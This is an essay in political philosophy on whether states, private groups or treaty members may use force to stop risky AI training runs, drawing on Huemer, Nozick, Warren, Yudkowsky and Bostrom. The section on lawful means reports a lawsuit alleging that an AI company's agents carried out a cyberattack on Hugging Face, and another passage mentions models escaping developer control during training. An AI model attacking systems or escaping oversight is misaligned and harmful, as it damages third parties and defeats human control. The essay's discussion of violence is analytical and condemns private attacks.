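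The villager is doing the work of a police force, a prison and a tax office, yet most people would call him an extortionist. Huemer adds that even if the villager gave the thieves fair trials and published his rules in advance, he would still seem to have no right to the neighbour's money. Huemer infers that people excuse governments because they are governments, since people would not excuse a private person who did the same things.

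Huemer calls this supposed special status political authority. C4SS's *Political Authority with a Good Sense of Huemer* quotes his definition of it as a moral property that lets governments "coerce people in certain ways not permitted to anyone else" and obliges citizens to obey the government where they would not have to obey anyone else. The term therefore covers both a state's legitimacy and the duty to obey, which Cato Unbound's *Moral Philosophy, Obligation, and Some Concerns* (2013) lists as two separate elements.

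Huemer describes his standard test for theories of authority in a draft that Econlib quotes at length. He imagines a private group that shares the feature that supposedly gives the state its authority. For example, some theories say a state may enforce terms that any reasonable person would accept. But an employer who offers a fair contract may not force anyone to sign it.

In another example, a professor takes some students to a bar and suggests that everyone pay for their own drinks, but the students vote that the professor should pay for them all. Few people would think the vote obliges him to pay. Thomas Christiano's theory implies that someone who defies a democratic vote treats the others as inferiors. Huemer replies that if the students threatened to lock the professor in a room until he paid, they would be the ones treating someone as an inferior.

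This example works less well against Kant, because the professor and the students can each pay for their own drinks. They don't need a common standard, whereas people who share a danger do. But suppose Huemer is right anyway. His conclusion is roughly that a state may coerce people only where a private person or organisation would be allowed to.

### Bailing out the lifeboat

Denying that states have special authority still leaves room for coercion. Huemer thinks that important enough needs can override people's rights. In a comment on Econlib, he says that almost everyone is a "moderate deontologist" about how individuals should treat each other, meaning they treat the constraint against coercion as pro tanto.

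Huemer accepts that if a lifeboat is taking on water and too few of the passengers are willing to bail, you may point a gun at them and order them to help. But you need "a correct (or at least well-justified) plan for saving the boat", as Econlib quotes him, and you may coerce people only to make them cooperate with that plan. You couldn't use the gun to make them give up smoking. Huemer draws the same limit for governments in his essay for Cato Unbound (2013). If a state is needed to prevent a war of all against all, it may use only the minimum coercion that prevents the war.

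By this standard, a ministry could use force to stop an AI project that was about to kill everyone, and so, apparently, could a private group in the same position. The ministry could not use force to protect a favoured company from competition. The AI developer would also have less to complain about than the passengers, because the developer would be creating the danger and they did nothing to cause the leak.

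However, the danger in the lifeboat is obvious to everyone aboard, whereas most training runs won't end in disaster and nobody can tell whether a particular one will. Huemer's argument therefore leaves open how likely a disaster has to be before someone may use force to prevent it.

### Nozick on acts that might hurt people

Robert Nozick took up this problem in the chapter "Prohibition, Compensation, and Risk" of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He thought of rights as boundaries around people, which others may not cross without consent. Hitting someone clearly crosses a boundary, but acts that only might hurt someone are harder to judge. *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick's Attempt to Justify the State* (Warren 2026) quotes Nozick's admission that these acts "pose serious problems for a natural-rights position".

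A rule against every act that might cross someone's boundary would forbid most of ordinary life, because driving to work, flying a plane over a town and lighting a stove all carry some chance of killing a stranger. A rule could instead forbid only acts above a certain level of risk, but Nozick saw no principled way for a theory of rights to choose the level. Stealing a penny violates a right even though the loss is tiny, so it is hard to explain why imposing a tiny chance of a large loss would not violate one.

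The opposite rule would let people take any risk, provided they pay for the damage afterwards. Nozick thought this was too lax. Someone who knows that a stranger may break his arm next month will be afraid all month, even if the stranger has promised to pay him well. A dead victim can't collect compensation, and the person who killed him may not have enough to pay. The rule is useless against the worst AI risks, since if everyone died, nobody would be left to pay or be paid.

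Nozick's solution was to let people forbid some dangerous acts if they compensate those whom the ban puts at a disadvantage. In his example, people may stop a man with epilepsy from driving because he might have a seizure at the wheel. But he hasn't hurt anyone, and he needs to get around as much as they do. Since the ban burdens him for their safety, they should make up for the disadvantage, for instance by helping to pay for taxis.

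Nozick suggested compensating people who are forbidden from a dangerous activity only if it is one that most people engage in and that matters in their lives, such as driving. This excludes a man who plays Russian roulette on strangers and a factory that uses an unusually dangerous process. Nozick admitted he was uneasy about relying on a principle whose details he had not worked out.

Training a large AI model is much more like the factory's process than like driving, so on Nozick's suggestion, the company in the training-run case could not demand compensation for the model it never finished. It would have a better claim if the ministry kept the chips permanently, because the company could have used them for smaller runs that endanger nobody.

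An individual researcher might be owed more than the company. The draft treaty for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would ban some people from teaching or publishing in the field they trained for. Earning a living and talking about one's work are ordinary parts of life, like driving, so by Nozick's reasoning the people the ban protects should help the researcher start again in another field.

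### Warren's robbers

Nozick used the principle in a larger argument that a state could arise without violating anyone's rights. He imagined a world without government in which people hire private protection agencies, until one agency dominates each area. That agency becomes a minimal state when it stops outsiders from using methods it considers unreliable to punish its clients, and compensates those outsiders by offering them its protection, sometimes at a reduced price.

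Jared Warren, a philosopher at Stanford, thinks this argument fails, largely because of what it says about risk. He quotes Murray Rothbard's reply that once people may use force against "risky" activities, "the sky is the limit". Warren particularly objects that Nozick's agency may forbid a method merely because the agency knows too little about it. A regulator with this power could ban almost any new technology. The objection also seems to apply to the draft treaty's rule for switching off chips that inspectors can't account for.

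Warren would permit force against aggressive acts, and he doesn't think a threshold of probability can define them. An armed robber breaking into your home is committing an aggressive act, so you may use force against him, even though his gun may turn out to be a toy. Known robbers who meet for pizza are not committing one, so you may not use force against them, even though their meeting makes a robbery more likely.

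The managers in the training-run case are not attacking anyone, so Warren's distinction seems to protect them. But he concedes in a footnote that the distinction would not obviously justify bans on drunk driving or dangerous science experiments, which would include frontier training runs if the people who fear AI are right. This is a serious gap, because a drunk driver usually wants to get home without hurting anyone, and it would be absurd to make the police wait until he hits somebody.

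Warren also discusses Professor Evil, who has designed a machine that will destroy reality at the press of a button. Natural-rights theorists disagree about whether rights have exceptions for such cases. Warren would allow killing a mad scientist to save the world, but not torturing an innocent child to satisfy Martian blackmailers. He therefore accepts lethal force against someone who is about to cause a catastrophe. He and the advocates of AI regulation disagree about how close and how likely the catastrophe must be before force is justified.

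He also doubts that anyone can set fair compensation unless the parties bargain freely, and objects that Nozick's payment would count as compensation even if the recipient refused it. The managers might say that their unfinished model was worth billions, while the ministry thought it was worth less than nothing. But courts set a price whenever a government takes someone's land to build a road. That price may be too low, which is a reason to set it more carefully, but even a low price leaves the owner better off than no payment would.

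### A 1% chance of killing everyone

Suppose a project has a 1% chance of killing all 8 billion people on Earth. That is an average of 80 million deaths, but many deontologists dislike adding up harms across people, since the same reasoning could justify killing a healthy visitor for his organs to save five patients.

If the project has a 1% chance of killing everyone, it puts a 1% risk of death on each person. Any one of them could object to that risk on their own behalf, so the case for stopping the project doesn't depend on adding up the harms to 8 billion people. Similarly, if someone aimed a revolver with a hundred chambers and one bullet at a stranger and was about to pull the trigger, a bystander would be allowed to knock the gun away, even though it probably wouldn't have fired.

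Ordinary law forbids much smaller risks. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimated that American adults drove after drinking too much about 112 million times in 2010. Crashes involving drunk drivers killed roughly 10,000 people that year, or about one death for every 11,000 of those trips, and many of the dead were the drivers. The AI project's 1% risk is about 110 times as high, and the project imposes it on every person, whereas a drunk driver's 1 in 11,000 is the chance that anyone dies.

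Ordinary driving is a harder comparison. An American's lifetime chance of dying in a road crash is also about 1%, and almost nobody wants to ban cars. But this risk comes from millions of drivers over a lifetime, and most of the people who bear it also drive. Each driver must by law pass a test, carry insurance and stay sober. AI developers can use the comparison to argue against a total ban, but hardly against licences.

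Some philosophers would say that if the project ends well, it has wronged nobody, because nobody died. Others hold that people have a right not to have such risks imposed on them, a view that Warren says became more common after Nozick. The dispute matters less for prevention than for blame and compensation afterwards, because the bystander has to decide whether to intervene before anyone knows whether the revolver will fire.

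The people most worried about AI would consider 1% low. Yudkowsky and Soares argued in 2025 that superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone if anybody built it with anything like present methods. In September 2025, Dario Amodei put the chance of things going very badly at 25%, though that could mean something much less bad than extinction. Most researchers in the survey that Scher and colleagues cite put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction below 10%.

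These estimates cover AI as a whole, and one project usually carries only part of the risk. If a hundred projects shared a 10% risk equally, each would have about a 0.1% chance of causing the disaster. That is still eleven times the risk from a drunk driver's trip.

The company in the training-run case is probably far below even that. Its run is about the size of the one that produced gpt-oss-120B, which OpenAI released in 2025 without causing mass deaths. So the state can't justify stopping this run by force on the grounds that a model of this size is known to be dangerous. A defender of the cap could say that training methods keep improving, so a run of the same size might be dangerous in a few years, and that officials need a simple limit they can check. Alcohol limits for drivers similarly catch some people who would have driven safely. But a driver just over the limit is more dangerous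 than a sober one, while there is little evidence that a run just over 10²⁴ FLOP is dangerous today. Without political authority, it is much easier to justify stopping a frontier project than enforcing a cap this low.

### The conditions for defensive force

Even a serious risk does not permit every kind of force. Philosophers usually say that defensive force, which people use to stop a threat to themselves or others, must meet several conditions.

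The first condition concerns responsibility. People responsible for a threat have less right to complain about force that stops it, even if they mean no harm. In Jeff McMahan's example, a careful driver's car goes out of control through a freak accident and heads towards a pedestrian, who can save herself only by blowing up the car with the driver in it. McMahan thinks she may do so, because the driver chose to drive, knowing that it might endanger others. Some philosophers disagree and think the driver is as innocent as the pedestrian.

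AI managers who start a dangerous run after public warnings are more responsible than this driver, because they know more about the danger and have weeks to stop. Their engineers share some responsibility because they run the machines. A cleaner at the data centre and a university that rents chips in the same building for weather forecasts have almost none. The university could fairly complain if the ministry cut power to the whole site.

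Force must also be necessary, meaning that no gentler method would work about as well. The unauthorised run takes ten weeks, so the ministry has time to write to the managers and go to court before it sends anyone to cut a chain. If a model becomes dangerous only once people use it, the ministry could let the company finish training and then inspect the model. Waiting would not be safe if the model might escape its developers' control during training or testing, which is one reason Amodei wants the government to be able to block internal training too.

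The harm done by force must be proportionate to the harm it prevents. The company's chips cost about $62 million, which is very little compared with a 1% chance of killing everyone. But the same reasoning would permit attacking almost any experiment that someone could connect with human extinction. Even a one in a billion chance of killing everyone comes to eight deaths on average, and many people would accept destroying a great deal of someone else's property to save eight lives.

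Considering each person's complaint separately avoids this problem. A one in a billion chance of death is much smaller than an American's chance of being killed by lightning in a given year, so nobody would have a strong complaint about it. The reasoning that gives each person a strong complaint about a 1% risk therefore does not justify forcibly stopping developers whose projects carry only a remote risk.

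Finally, force is justified only if it has a reasonable prospect of success. Suppose four companies each run a separate project with a 1% chance of killing everyone. The total risk is 1 − 0.99⁴, or about 3.9%. Stopping one company reduces it to about 3.0%, which is well worth doing. But if the four are racing to build the same dangerous system, and the disaster will come from whichever finishes first, stopping one may only change which company that is. The managers of the stopped company could then object that the police had taken their property without reducing the risk.

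Force can also make matters worse. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, warns that a badly run moratorium could push AI development to less regulated places or increase militarisation. It could also let unused computing power or better algorithms build up, making progress more sudden when it resumed. An advocate who justifies a law as defensive force therefore needs evidence about the effects of that particular law.

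### If experts disagree about the risk

Many informed people think the chance of an AI catastrophe is very small. They might say that nobody may use force based on a guess, especially if the state has no special right to decide between the experts.

People sometimes act rightly on uncertain evidence. Warren points out that the victim of an armed robbery cannot be sure that the gun is real or loaded. If it turns out to be a toy, we blame the robber and not the victim who fought back. But the robber gave the victim a very good reason to be afraid, and it is less obvious that a company gives others such a reason by training a model it sincerely believes is safe.

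Suppose an official thinks there is a one in ten chance that the pessimists are right. She takes their view to be that the risk of extinction is 90%, and she assumes there is no risk if they are wrong. Her own estimate of the risk is then 9%, even though she is fairly sure that the pessimists are mistaken. For her estimate to fall below 0.1%, she would have to give them about one chance in a thousand of being right, which takes a lot of confidence about a technology that nobody fully understands.

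The arithmetic is not enough on its own, because a cult that was certain the world was about to end could use it too. The official first needs reasons for taking the pessimists seriously, such as experiments, the record of how AI systems behave, and arguments that survive criticism. It helps that many of the people who are worried build these systems for a living. The cult has no comparable evidence, so it may not force others to act on its prediction.

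The strength of the evidence also affects which measures are permissible. A disputed risk can justify a 90-day wait or a compulsory test, since a company can recover from these if the fears turn out to be baseless. It is much harder to justify sending someone to prison for ten years over a danger that half the experts think is imaginary. Restricting enforcement to mild measures doesn't help if the catastrophe would come before anyone could gather better evidence, as Yudkowsky and Soares fear. But they would have to show that the danger is close, and under Huemer's standard, having persuaded a government would not count as evidence.

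### The surgeon at gunpoint

Stopping AI development could also kill people by delaying cures. Bostrom argues that building superintelligence is more like having risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill you than like playing Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could prevent most of these deaths by curing diseases and reversing ageing.

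His simplest model assumes that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and 1,400 years with it. If *x* is the chance that it kills everyone at once, building it lengthens the average life when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the highest acceptable risk would be one in three.

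Matthew Barnett, who favours faster AI development, gave the argument a more deontological form in the online debate about Bostrom's paper. He says that if someone held a surgeon at gunpoint to prevent an operation that would have saved your life, that person would have harmed you. He thinks a government does the same if it forcibly stops AI companies from speeding up medical breakthroughs, and that this is very different from merely choosing not to work on a cure.

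This is a strong argument. If I pull away a rope that someone else has thrown to a drowning swimmer, I have done much more than fail to help him. Advocates of a pause should accept that it could harm sick people, and that they would share responsibility for the harm if the pause was a mistake.

But Barnett's surgeon endangers nobody else. Suppose his equipment has a 1% chance of blowing up the hospital, and the other patients have not agreed to the risk. A guard who stops the operation still harms the patient on the table, but most people would think the guard was right. The philosopher Philippa Foot gave a similar example, in which a driver hurrying to rescue five people can reach them only by running over someone trapped on the road. He must not do it, because the five have no right to a rescue that kills somebody else. The size of the risk matters, since an ambulance may drive fast even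 though this puts pedestrians at slightly more risk. Barnett admits that his case depends largely on the risk from AI being low.

Bostrom could reply that the people AI endangers are mostly the same people it would cure, so they are more like a single patient facing an operation with good odds than like bystanders. But a surgeon must not operate on a conscious patient who refuses, however good the odds. Huemer himself insists on this when he argues against social contract theories. According to Mazik, Huemer thinks that what someone would have agreed to counts only when they can't be asked.

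Some people, if asked, would refuse to accept the risk of developing superintelligence quickly. Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the case for speeding up AI "abhorrent" in present circumstances. He is 58, and he thinks the race to superintelligence threatens his chances of reaching 65. Other people would accept the risk, and *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* notes that the old and the sick generally have more reason to want an early launch. A woman of 90 with cancer might reasonably take the risk for herself, but she cannot take it on behalf of her granddaughter. If the granddaughter refuses, her grandmother may miss out on a cure. That is a terrible thing to have to ask of anyone, but it is easier to defend than making the granddaughter risk her life for the cure.

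The length of the delay matters too. Suppose, generously to Barnett, that superintelligence would end all deaths from other causes on the day it arrived. Each day of delay would then lose 170,000 lives. Removing a 1% chance of killing everyone would save 80 million lives on average, about as many as would be lost in a 470-day delay. A 90-day delay would save more lives than it lost if it reduced the risk by more than about 0.2 percentage points. Since cures would take time to develop and reach patients, a delay would probably lose fewer lives than this.

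In Bostrom's more detailed models, it is often best to pause for months or a few years once the technology is ready but before anyone fully deploys it. He also says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. The surgeon analogy is therefore a weak objection to the short waits Amodei proposes and a much stronger one to a treaty with no end date. Defensive force is permissible only while the threat lasts, so a government that banned AI training on these grounds would have to keep checking whether the danger remained and lift the ban if it did not.

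## If force against AI developers can be justified, why only by states?

If a state may use force to stop an AI project because it endangers other people, everyone else seems to have the same reason to use force. The private club that raided the data centre could say, as the police would, that it was protecting the public. An advocate of AI regulation must therefore either accept private force, which hardly any do, or explain why the police may do what the club may not. Some opponents use this argument against advocates. In *You can't trust violence*, an AI safety advocate complains that people keep saying anyone who really believed the warnings would already be attacking AI companies.

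On April 10, 2026, someone firebombed the San Francisco home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Nobody was hurt. According to Associated Press' *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026), police arrested a 20-year-old man who had allegedly written about "our impending extinction", and prosecutors charged him with attempted murder. Two groups that campaign about the dangers of AI, the Future of Life Institute and PauseAI, condemned the attack.

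### A short list of people to fear

Yudkowsky responded in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*. He grants that being shot by a police officer is no less harmful than being shot by anyone else, but argues that when force comes only from a country, a state, a county and a city, people can stay safe by learning four sets of rules. He wants Altman to fear lawful force from those four governments, but not violence from anyone else.

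The short list matters because even predictable enforcers can make conflicting demands. Suppose 30 private groups each publish a rule and predictably punish anyone who breaks it. One group punishes companies that train large AI models, and another punishes companies that delay medical breakthroughs by not training them, so nobody can obey every rule. The club can't easily claim to be the only exception, because the other 29 groups are just as sure of their causes.

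One commenter on the essay agreed that predictable punishment is better than vigilantism, but denied that predictable punishment always comes from states and vigilantism always from private people. The commenter's example is the English Civil War, in which Parliament fought King Charles I. The commenter thinks Parliament's force was legitimate because Parliament kept to norms that the king was violating, not because it was already part of the state. The history is less clear-cut, since the army expelled many members of Parliament before the rest put Charles on trial. But when a king and a parliament both claim to be the lawful government, people can't decide which side to support from the rule that only the state may use force.

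Another commenter, who lives in Russia, was surprised by how unintuitive the distinction felt. The commenter says that Russia's fraud law is broad enough to cover almost any business, and that the authorities used it against the opposition politician Alexei Navalny once he began his investigations. If everyone is guilty of something, trying to obey the law protects nobody, and officials can punish whomever they like.

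Yudkowsky can reply that he was describing a "high-functioning ideal state", and he says not all countries are like this. But the worldwide ban he wants would need enforcement in countries that are far from ideal. An advocate of such a ban should therefore prefer rules that leave officials little room for interpretation. A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP is fairly hard to abuse, whereas a ban on research that makes AI more capable could cover almost any computer scientist the government disliked.

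Predictability is a good reason to prefer lawful force, but states don't always provide it and a private group sometimes could, so it can't be the whole difference between the police and the club.

### "It would not work"

Yudkowsky also argues that private violence could not prevent the catastrophe. If one AI company closed, others would buy the chips it would have used. If the head of a laboratory tried to shut it down, the owners would replace him. Stopping 5% of AI research would not save 5% of people, because everyone would still die slightly later. He thinks that only a worldwide ban would help, and that states would have to enforce it, as a last resort with an airstrike on an illegal data centre. He compares violence by individuals to a parent killing puppies in the hope of curing a child's cancer, which would not work however desperate the parent was.

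This argument is convincing about an attack on one executive. But it also counts against laws that cover only one country, and Yudkowsky accepts that a national ban would not be enough. Some of his readers disagreed, and one pointed out that shutting down a leading laboratory might give the world months to agree on laws or make progress on safety, and that local efforts can add up.

If a delay is useful when a law causes it, it is also useful when violence causes it. The more important difference between laws and violence is in their side effects. *You can't trust violence* predicts that terrorism would discredit the movement and give governments an excuse to crack down on dissent. Governments might also start treating AI as a matter of national security, which would make public oversight and international cooperation harder.

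The evidence on whether violence helps a cause is limited. Yudkowsky says statistics favour nonviolent movements, at least in states with functioning police. The best-known research, by Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan, mostly concerns campaigns to win independence or overthrow a government, which are very different from a campaign for a compute cap. One commenter who had reviewed studies of protests was 80% confident that violent protests don't work and 90% confident that peaceful ones do. Another objected that few researchers would want to publish a paper showing that violence works. The studies support Yudkowsky, but it would be strange if the wrongness of firebombing someone's home depended on them.

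The objection that violence would not work is about results, but deontologists care about it too. Defensive force needs a reasonable prospect of success to be justified, and a person harmed for nothing has an especially strong complaint. But the objection no longer applies if an attack would succeed. Another commenter reported that people had asked Yudkowsky whether terrorism would be worthwhile if it were practical. Yudkowsky answered that he had not said so and linked to his older essay *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*. PauseAI's *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause* is more direct, calling the attacks on Altman "morally wrong" and rejecting personal attacks as unethical as well as bad for the cause.

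### Why it would be wrong even if it worked

One of Yudkowsky's readers asked whether there is "any fundamental moral principle which makes Non-State Violence always wrong". There probably isn't, since a woman may fight off an attacker without asking the police first. An explanation of why the club's raid is wrong has to be consistent with her right to do this.

One explanation is that the club acts on its own judgement in a dispute to which it is a party. Kant objected to this because one person's will can't be a law for everyone else. Another reason is practical and doesn't depend on his theory. Suppose 100 groups each decide independently whether a harmless AI company is about to cause a catastrophe, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that it is. If every group may act on its own conclusion, the chance that at least one attacks the company is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99.4%. If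 a single legislature with the same error rate decides for everyone, the chance is 5%.

The company therefore has a complaint even against a group that happens to be right, because the group is following a rule that would expose almost every harmless company to attack if others followed it too. Allowing only the most reliable group to act would not solve this, because the groups would also disagree about which one that is.

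The woman who fights off an attacker doesn't raise this problem, because she can see the attack, almost anyone in her place would reach the same conclusion, and she can't wait for a court. But a training run takes weeks, which leaves time to go to court, and well-informed people disagree about whether it is dangerous at all.

A related objection to private violence is that it denies its targets due process. Under the FRONTIER Act, a company could demand a hearing and eventually go to court. Whoever attacked Altman's home gave him no hearing. According to prosecutors, the attacker also tried to kill a security guard, who had even less to do with the risks of AI. The man accused of the attack does have due process protections. He pleaded not guilty in May, and his public defender said that he had been in a mental health crisis and that the charges were excessive, according to Rodriguez's report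 from the arraignment. In July a judge set a date for his preliminary hearing (ABC7 San Francisco, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*, 2026).

A careful private group might hold its own hearings, just as Huemer's villager could give the thieves fair trials. But if the group made a mistake, the company could not appeal, and voters could not replace the group's leaders. A state that punishes people without a fair hearing loses much of this advantage over a private group. So the commenter's example of Russia is also a problem for anyone who thinks a government's approval is enough to make force lawful.

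### While lawful means are open

Force must also be necessary, and private force against AI companies isn't necessary while people can use the law. Legislators in Washington are considering bills that would let the government stop a dangerous model, and California is already suing OpenAI. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI's AI agents carried out a cyberattack on the AI hosting platform Hugging Face for about two and a half days in July 2026, and that the company tested models it knew to be dangerous without proper oversight. The state is asking for an injunction as well as penalties.

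Someone who denies that states have any special authority can still condemn the club, because its use of force is unnecessary. In Huemer's village, nobody else was stopping the thieves. The club's country has police, courts and an elected legislature, so the club has a gentler way to get what it wants, even if the police have no more rights than anyone else.

One commenter, who thought technology companies had enough money to block any serious regulation, asked, "And when the Law refuses to act?" This is a reasonable worry, but a campaign that loses one vote can win the next. Another commenter, discussing the American Revolution, suggested that political violence is useful only when people have no alternative, such as democratic elections. Unlike the colonists, who could not vote for the British Parliament, American opponents of AI can vote for Congress.

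The necessity objection is still the least secure of these, because it depends on how much time is left. Someone who expects the catastrophe before the next election may believe that lawful means have already failed. The objection about private judgement still applies to him, since he has also decided for himself how little time is left. If Yudkowsky is right that the companies and their leaders are replaceable, violence would not save anyone even if time were that short.

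An attack meant to frighten people or attract attention also uses its victim merely as a means, which Kantians forbid. The document that police allegedly found on the accused man mentions the need to "lead by example". If other people would soon do Altman's work, killing him would not remove the danger and would only send a message to everyone else. That would be much worse than the club's raid, which at least aims to stop a particular training run.

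These objections don't rule out all private force. Most people think that the victims of a murderous government may resist it, and that anyone may stop a person who is visibly about to release a deadly virus. The objections apply to private force in a country with working courts and elections, against a danger that people dispute and have time to discuss. Under these conditions, an advocate can consistently ask for state enforcement and condemn the same act by a private group.

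### Boycotts, strikes and hunger strikes

Private individuals can also put pressure on AI companies without violence. PauseAI organises protests and petitions. Its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) argues that without peaceful movements, desperate people would act alone, with nobody to urge restraint. PauseAI US requires its volunteers to sign an agreement to be nonviolent and obey the law, according to its statement in *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices*.

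Suppose 100,000 customers who each pay an AI company $20 a month say they will cancel unless it delays its next model. The company could lose $2 million a month, more than the maximum fine for a single violation of California's SB 53. On Nozick's account, this could be coercion if the company gives in, because it expected to keep the money and would prefer to. But the company has no right to anyone's subscription, so Wertheimer would say the boycott threatens to leave it no worse off than it ought to be. Anderson would call this ordinary pressure. Wertheimer and Anderson have the better view here, because a constraint against coercion that ruled out the boycott would forbid customers to bargain with their own money.

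A boycott can become coercive if it spreads. If activists persuaded every bank and electricity company to refuse an AI company's business, the company could hardly operate, and this would probably count as coercion on Anderson's account. The activists would have nearly as much power over the company as a licensing office, without having to give reasons or allow an appeal.

A strike is different because it can be permissible even if it stops work on a model as completely as a police raid would, as it could if most of a laboratory's engineers refused to work on it. Such a strike may be coercive on Anderson's account, since the company can't do much without them. But the only way to rule out such strikes would be to force people to build something they think might kill their families, and someone who objects to coercion should find that much worse than the strike.

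Hunger strikes are harder to classify. Suppose a woman sits outside a laboratory and says she will not eat until its chief executive agrees to a public debate. If he agrees because he doesn't want her to suffer, this comes close to meeting Nozick's conditions for coercion, since she has deliberately made refusal less attractive to him. But she has no power over him in Anderson's sense, and he can walk past her every day without losing anything that belongs to him. One of Yudkowsky's commenters thought hunger strikes work because the striker can easily stop at any time. This makes them less like a threat and more like an appeal to conscience, though a fast to the death would put much more pressure on a decent person.

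### Blockades

A blockade is the clearest case of coercion among these tactics. Protesters who sit in front of every entrance physically keep the staff out, regardless of what the staff want. Most people would call a blockade nonviolent because it need not injure anyone or break anything, but it is still force in the relevant sense.

Activists disagree about how far nonviolence extends. In *You can't trust violence*, an advocate reports that Stop AI, a group separate from PauseAI, counts property damage as violence. The advocate agrees, partly because such damage can escalate and accidentally hurt people, but would not call graffiti violence. JBizNews' *Pause AI and Stop AI* says that the attack on Altman's home renewed scrutiny of Stop AI's 2025 direct actions against OpenAI, although Stop AI too condemned the attack.

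If a blockade is coercive, the objections to the club also apply to the protesters, who are enforcing their own judgement without a hearing. But a short blockade does far less harm than a raid. Rawls defended some civil disobedience, in which protesters break the law openly and without violence to change a law or policy, and accept the legal consequences. People who block a door for an afternoon and accept arrest are appealing to the public and leaving the decision to the legislature, while people who mean to keep the laboratory closed until it gives in are trying to make the decision themselves.

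An advocate who blocks a laboratory's front door is running a blockade, as were the two engineers who chained the doors of the machine hall for the opposite cause. If she thinks the police were right to cut their chain, she should accept that the police may also carry her away.

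## May an AI treaty be enforced against countries that never joined it?

Suppose the company in the training-run case ships its 2,000 H100s abroad and restarts the run in a non-party, a country that has not joined the treaty. The country's parliament has voted against joining, the company breaks no law there, and the local police guard its building. May the treaty's members stop the run anyway?

Most of the theories that could justify the raid at home give little support for enforcing a treaty against a country that never joined it. The country's citizens never consented to the treaty, as Locke would require, and had no equal say in writing it, as Christiano would require. Kant's argument depends on a shared legislature and courts, which two countries usually lack. The arguments about danger still apply across a border. A bystander may knock a revolver out of a foreigner's hand as readily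 as out of a neighbour's, and Wellman's case for forced contributions to a rescue doesn't obviously apply only within one country. Members who want to use force against a non-party therefore have to justify it almost entirely by the risk, as Huemer would require even at home.

Advocates of a strict treaty can't leave alone the countries that don't join. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused AI development by itself, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without enforcing the pause elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

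### The airstrike in TIME

In TIME on March 29, 2023, Yudkowsky called for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on training the most powerful AI models, with no exceptions for governments or armies. He was responding to an open letter that asked for a six-month pause, which he thought far too little. If a country outside the agreement was building a large cluster of AI chips, he wrote, other countries should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", even at some risk of a nuclear exchange.

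Some readers thought he was proposing nuclear strikes on countries that refused to sign. Two days later he replied that he meant conventional strikes and still opposed any first use of nuclear weapons. The nuclear risk he had in mind was retaliation by the country whose data centre had been destroyed. That is a fair reading of what he wrote, but the risk is the same whichever side uses nuclear weapons first.

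Readers also disagreed about whether bombing a country that never joined a treaty counts as enforcing it. Yudkowsky's defenders suggested that a country that openly made biological weapons would eventually face force too, even if it had never signed the Biological Weapons Convention. They expected diplomacy and sanctions to come first, and thought most small countries would give way. His critics replied that a country that never signed has broken no promise, so bombing it is simply an attack. One commenter on a repost of his article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, took its call for pre-emptive strikes as a reason to reject naive utilitarianism, the habit of doing shocking things because a calculation of their consequences seems to justify them.

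The critics are right about the word "enforcement", and Yudkowsky more or less agrees. He accepts that most agreements bind only the countries that sign them, and that an alliance which announced it would strike a non-signatory would be "extraordinary". He defends such an alliance by arguing that a plan needing every country's consent would be impossible. The members can promise each other not to object to a strike, but against a country that made no such promise, they have only whatever right to protect themselves they had before they signed.

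He also wants members to announce in advance what would make them attack, because he blames both world wars partly on unclear threats. Scher and colleagues likewise think an explicit threat deters better, and that writing it down allows the drafters to limit it. A non-party that knows the rule can avoid an attack by complying, which it couldn't do without warning, though the threat may still be unjust.

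### What Article XII allows

Article XII of the draft treaty for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, titled "Protective Actions", would allow enforcement against countries that never joined. It invokes Article 51 of the United Nations Charter, which preserves states' right to self-defence. Its rationale is that superintelligence could arrive so fast and do so much harm that self-defence may require acting first.

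Before it acts, a member needs "credible evidence" that a state or anyone else, inside or outside the treaty, is trying to develop superintelligence in violation of the treaty's limits, or imminently intends to. This is less demanding than it sounds, because the draft counts any unauthorised run above the compute cap as an attempt to build superintelligence, so the company's run abroad would qualify. The wording also implies that a non-party can violate articles it never accepted.

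Members should normally try other measures first, such as trade restrictions, economic sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. The draft makes an exception for emergencies and "time-sensitive situations". This exception could easily apply so often that the rule has little effect, since the company needs only ten weeks to finish its run and sanctions can take years to work.

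If gentler measures fail, a member may sabotage the project by cyberattack, seize the chips, disable the buildings or destroy the hardware by military action. The action must be necessary and proportionate, and may not be a pretext for taking territory, changing the government or pursuing wider military aims. As soon as security permits, the member must publish a statement naming the targets and the conditions for stopping, and it must stop once those conditions are met. It must also minimise harm to civilians and essential services, but only "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements".

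No vote is needed beforehand, so a single member can decide that the evidence is good enough. The agency's council reviews the action afterwards and reports to a conference of all the members. If it finds that the force was unnecessary, disproportionate or badly aimed, it can call for sanctions on the attacker, or even recommend Protective Actions against it. This review might restrain a small member, but it seems less likely to restrain the United States.

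The draft also treats a non-party worse than a member suspected of the same thing. A member that raises a concern about another must notify it, and the accused member has 36 hours to acknowledge the notice and five days to explain itself. The council may ask a non-party for information, but the draft doesn't entitle the non-party to a hearing or to a reply to its explanation. Requiring members to offer an inspection before they attack could fix much of this, because an attack would be unnecessary if inspectors found that the data centre was being used for something like weather forecasting.

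### Chips, and leaving the treaty

Members would refuse to sell AI chips, or the machines that make them, to non-parties in nearly all cases. They could sell other advanced chips to non-parties only if the agency authorised and tracked the sale. The draft defines an advanced chip as any made with a 28-nanometre process or better, which includes the processors in ordinary phones and laptops. A non-party might therefore need a foreign agency's approval to import computers for its schools.

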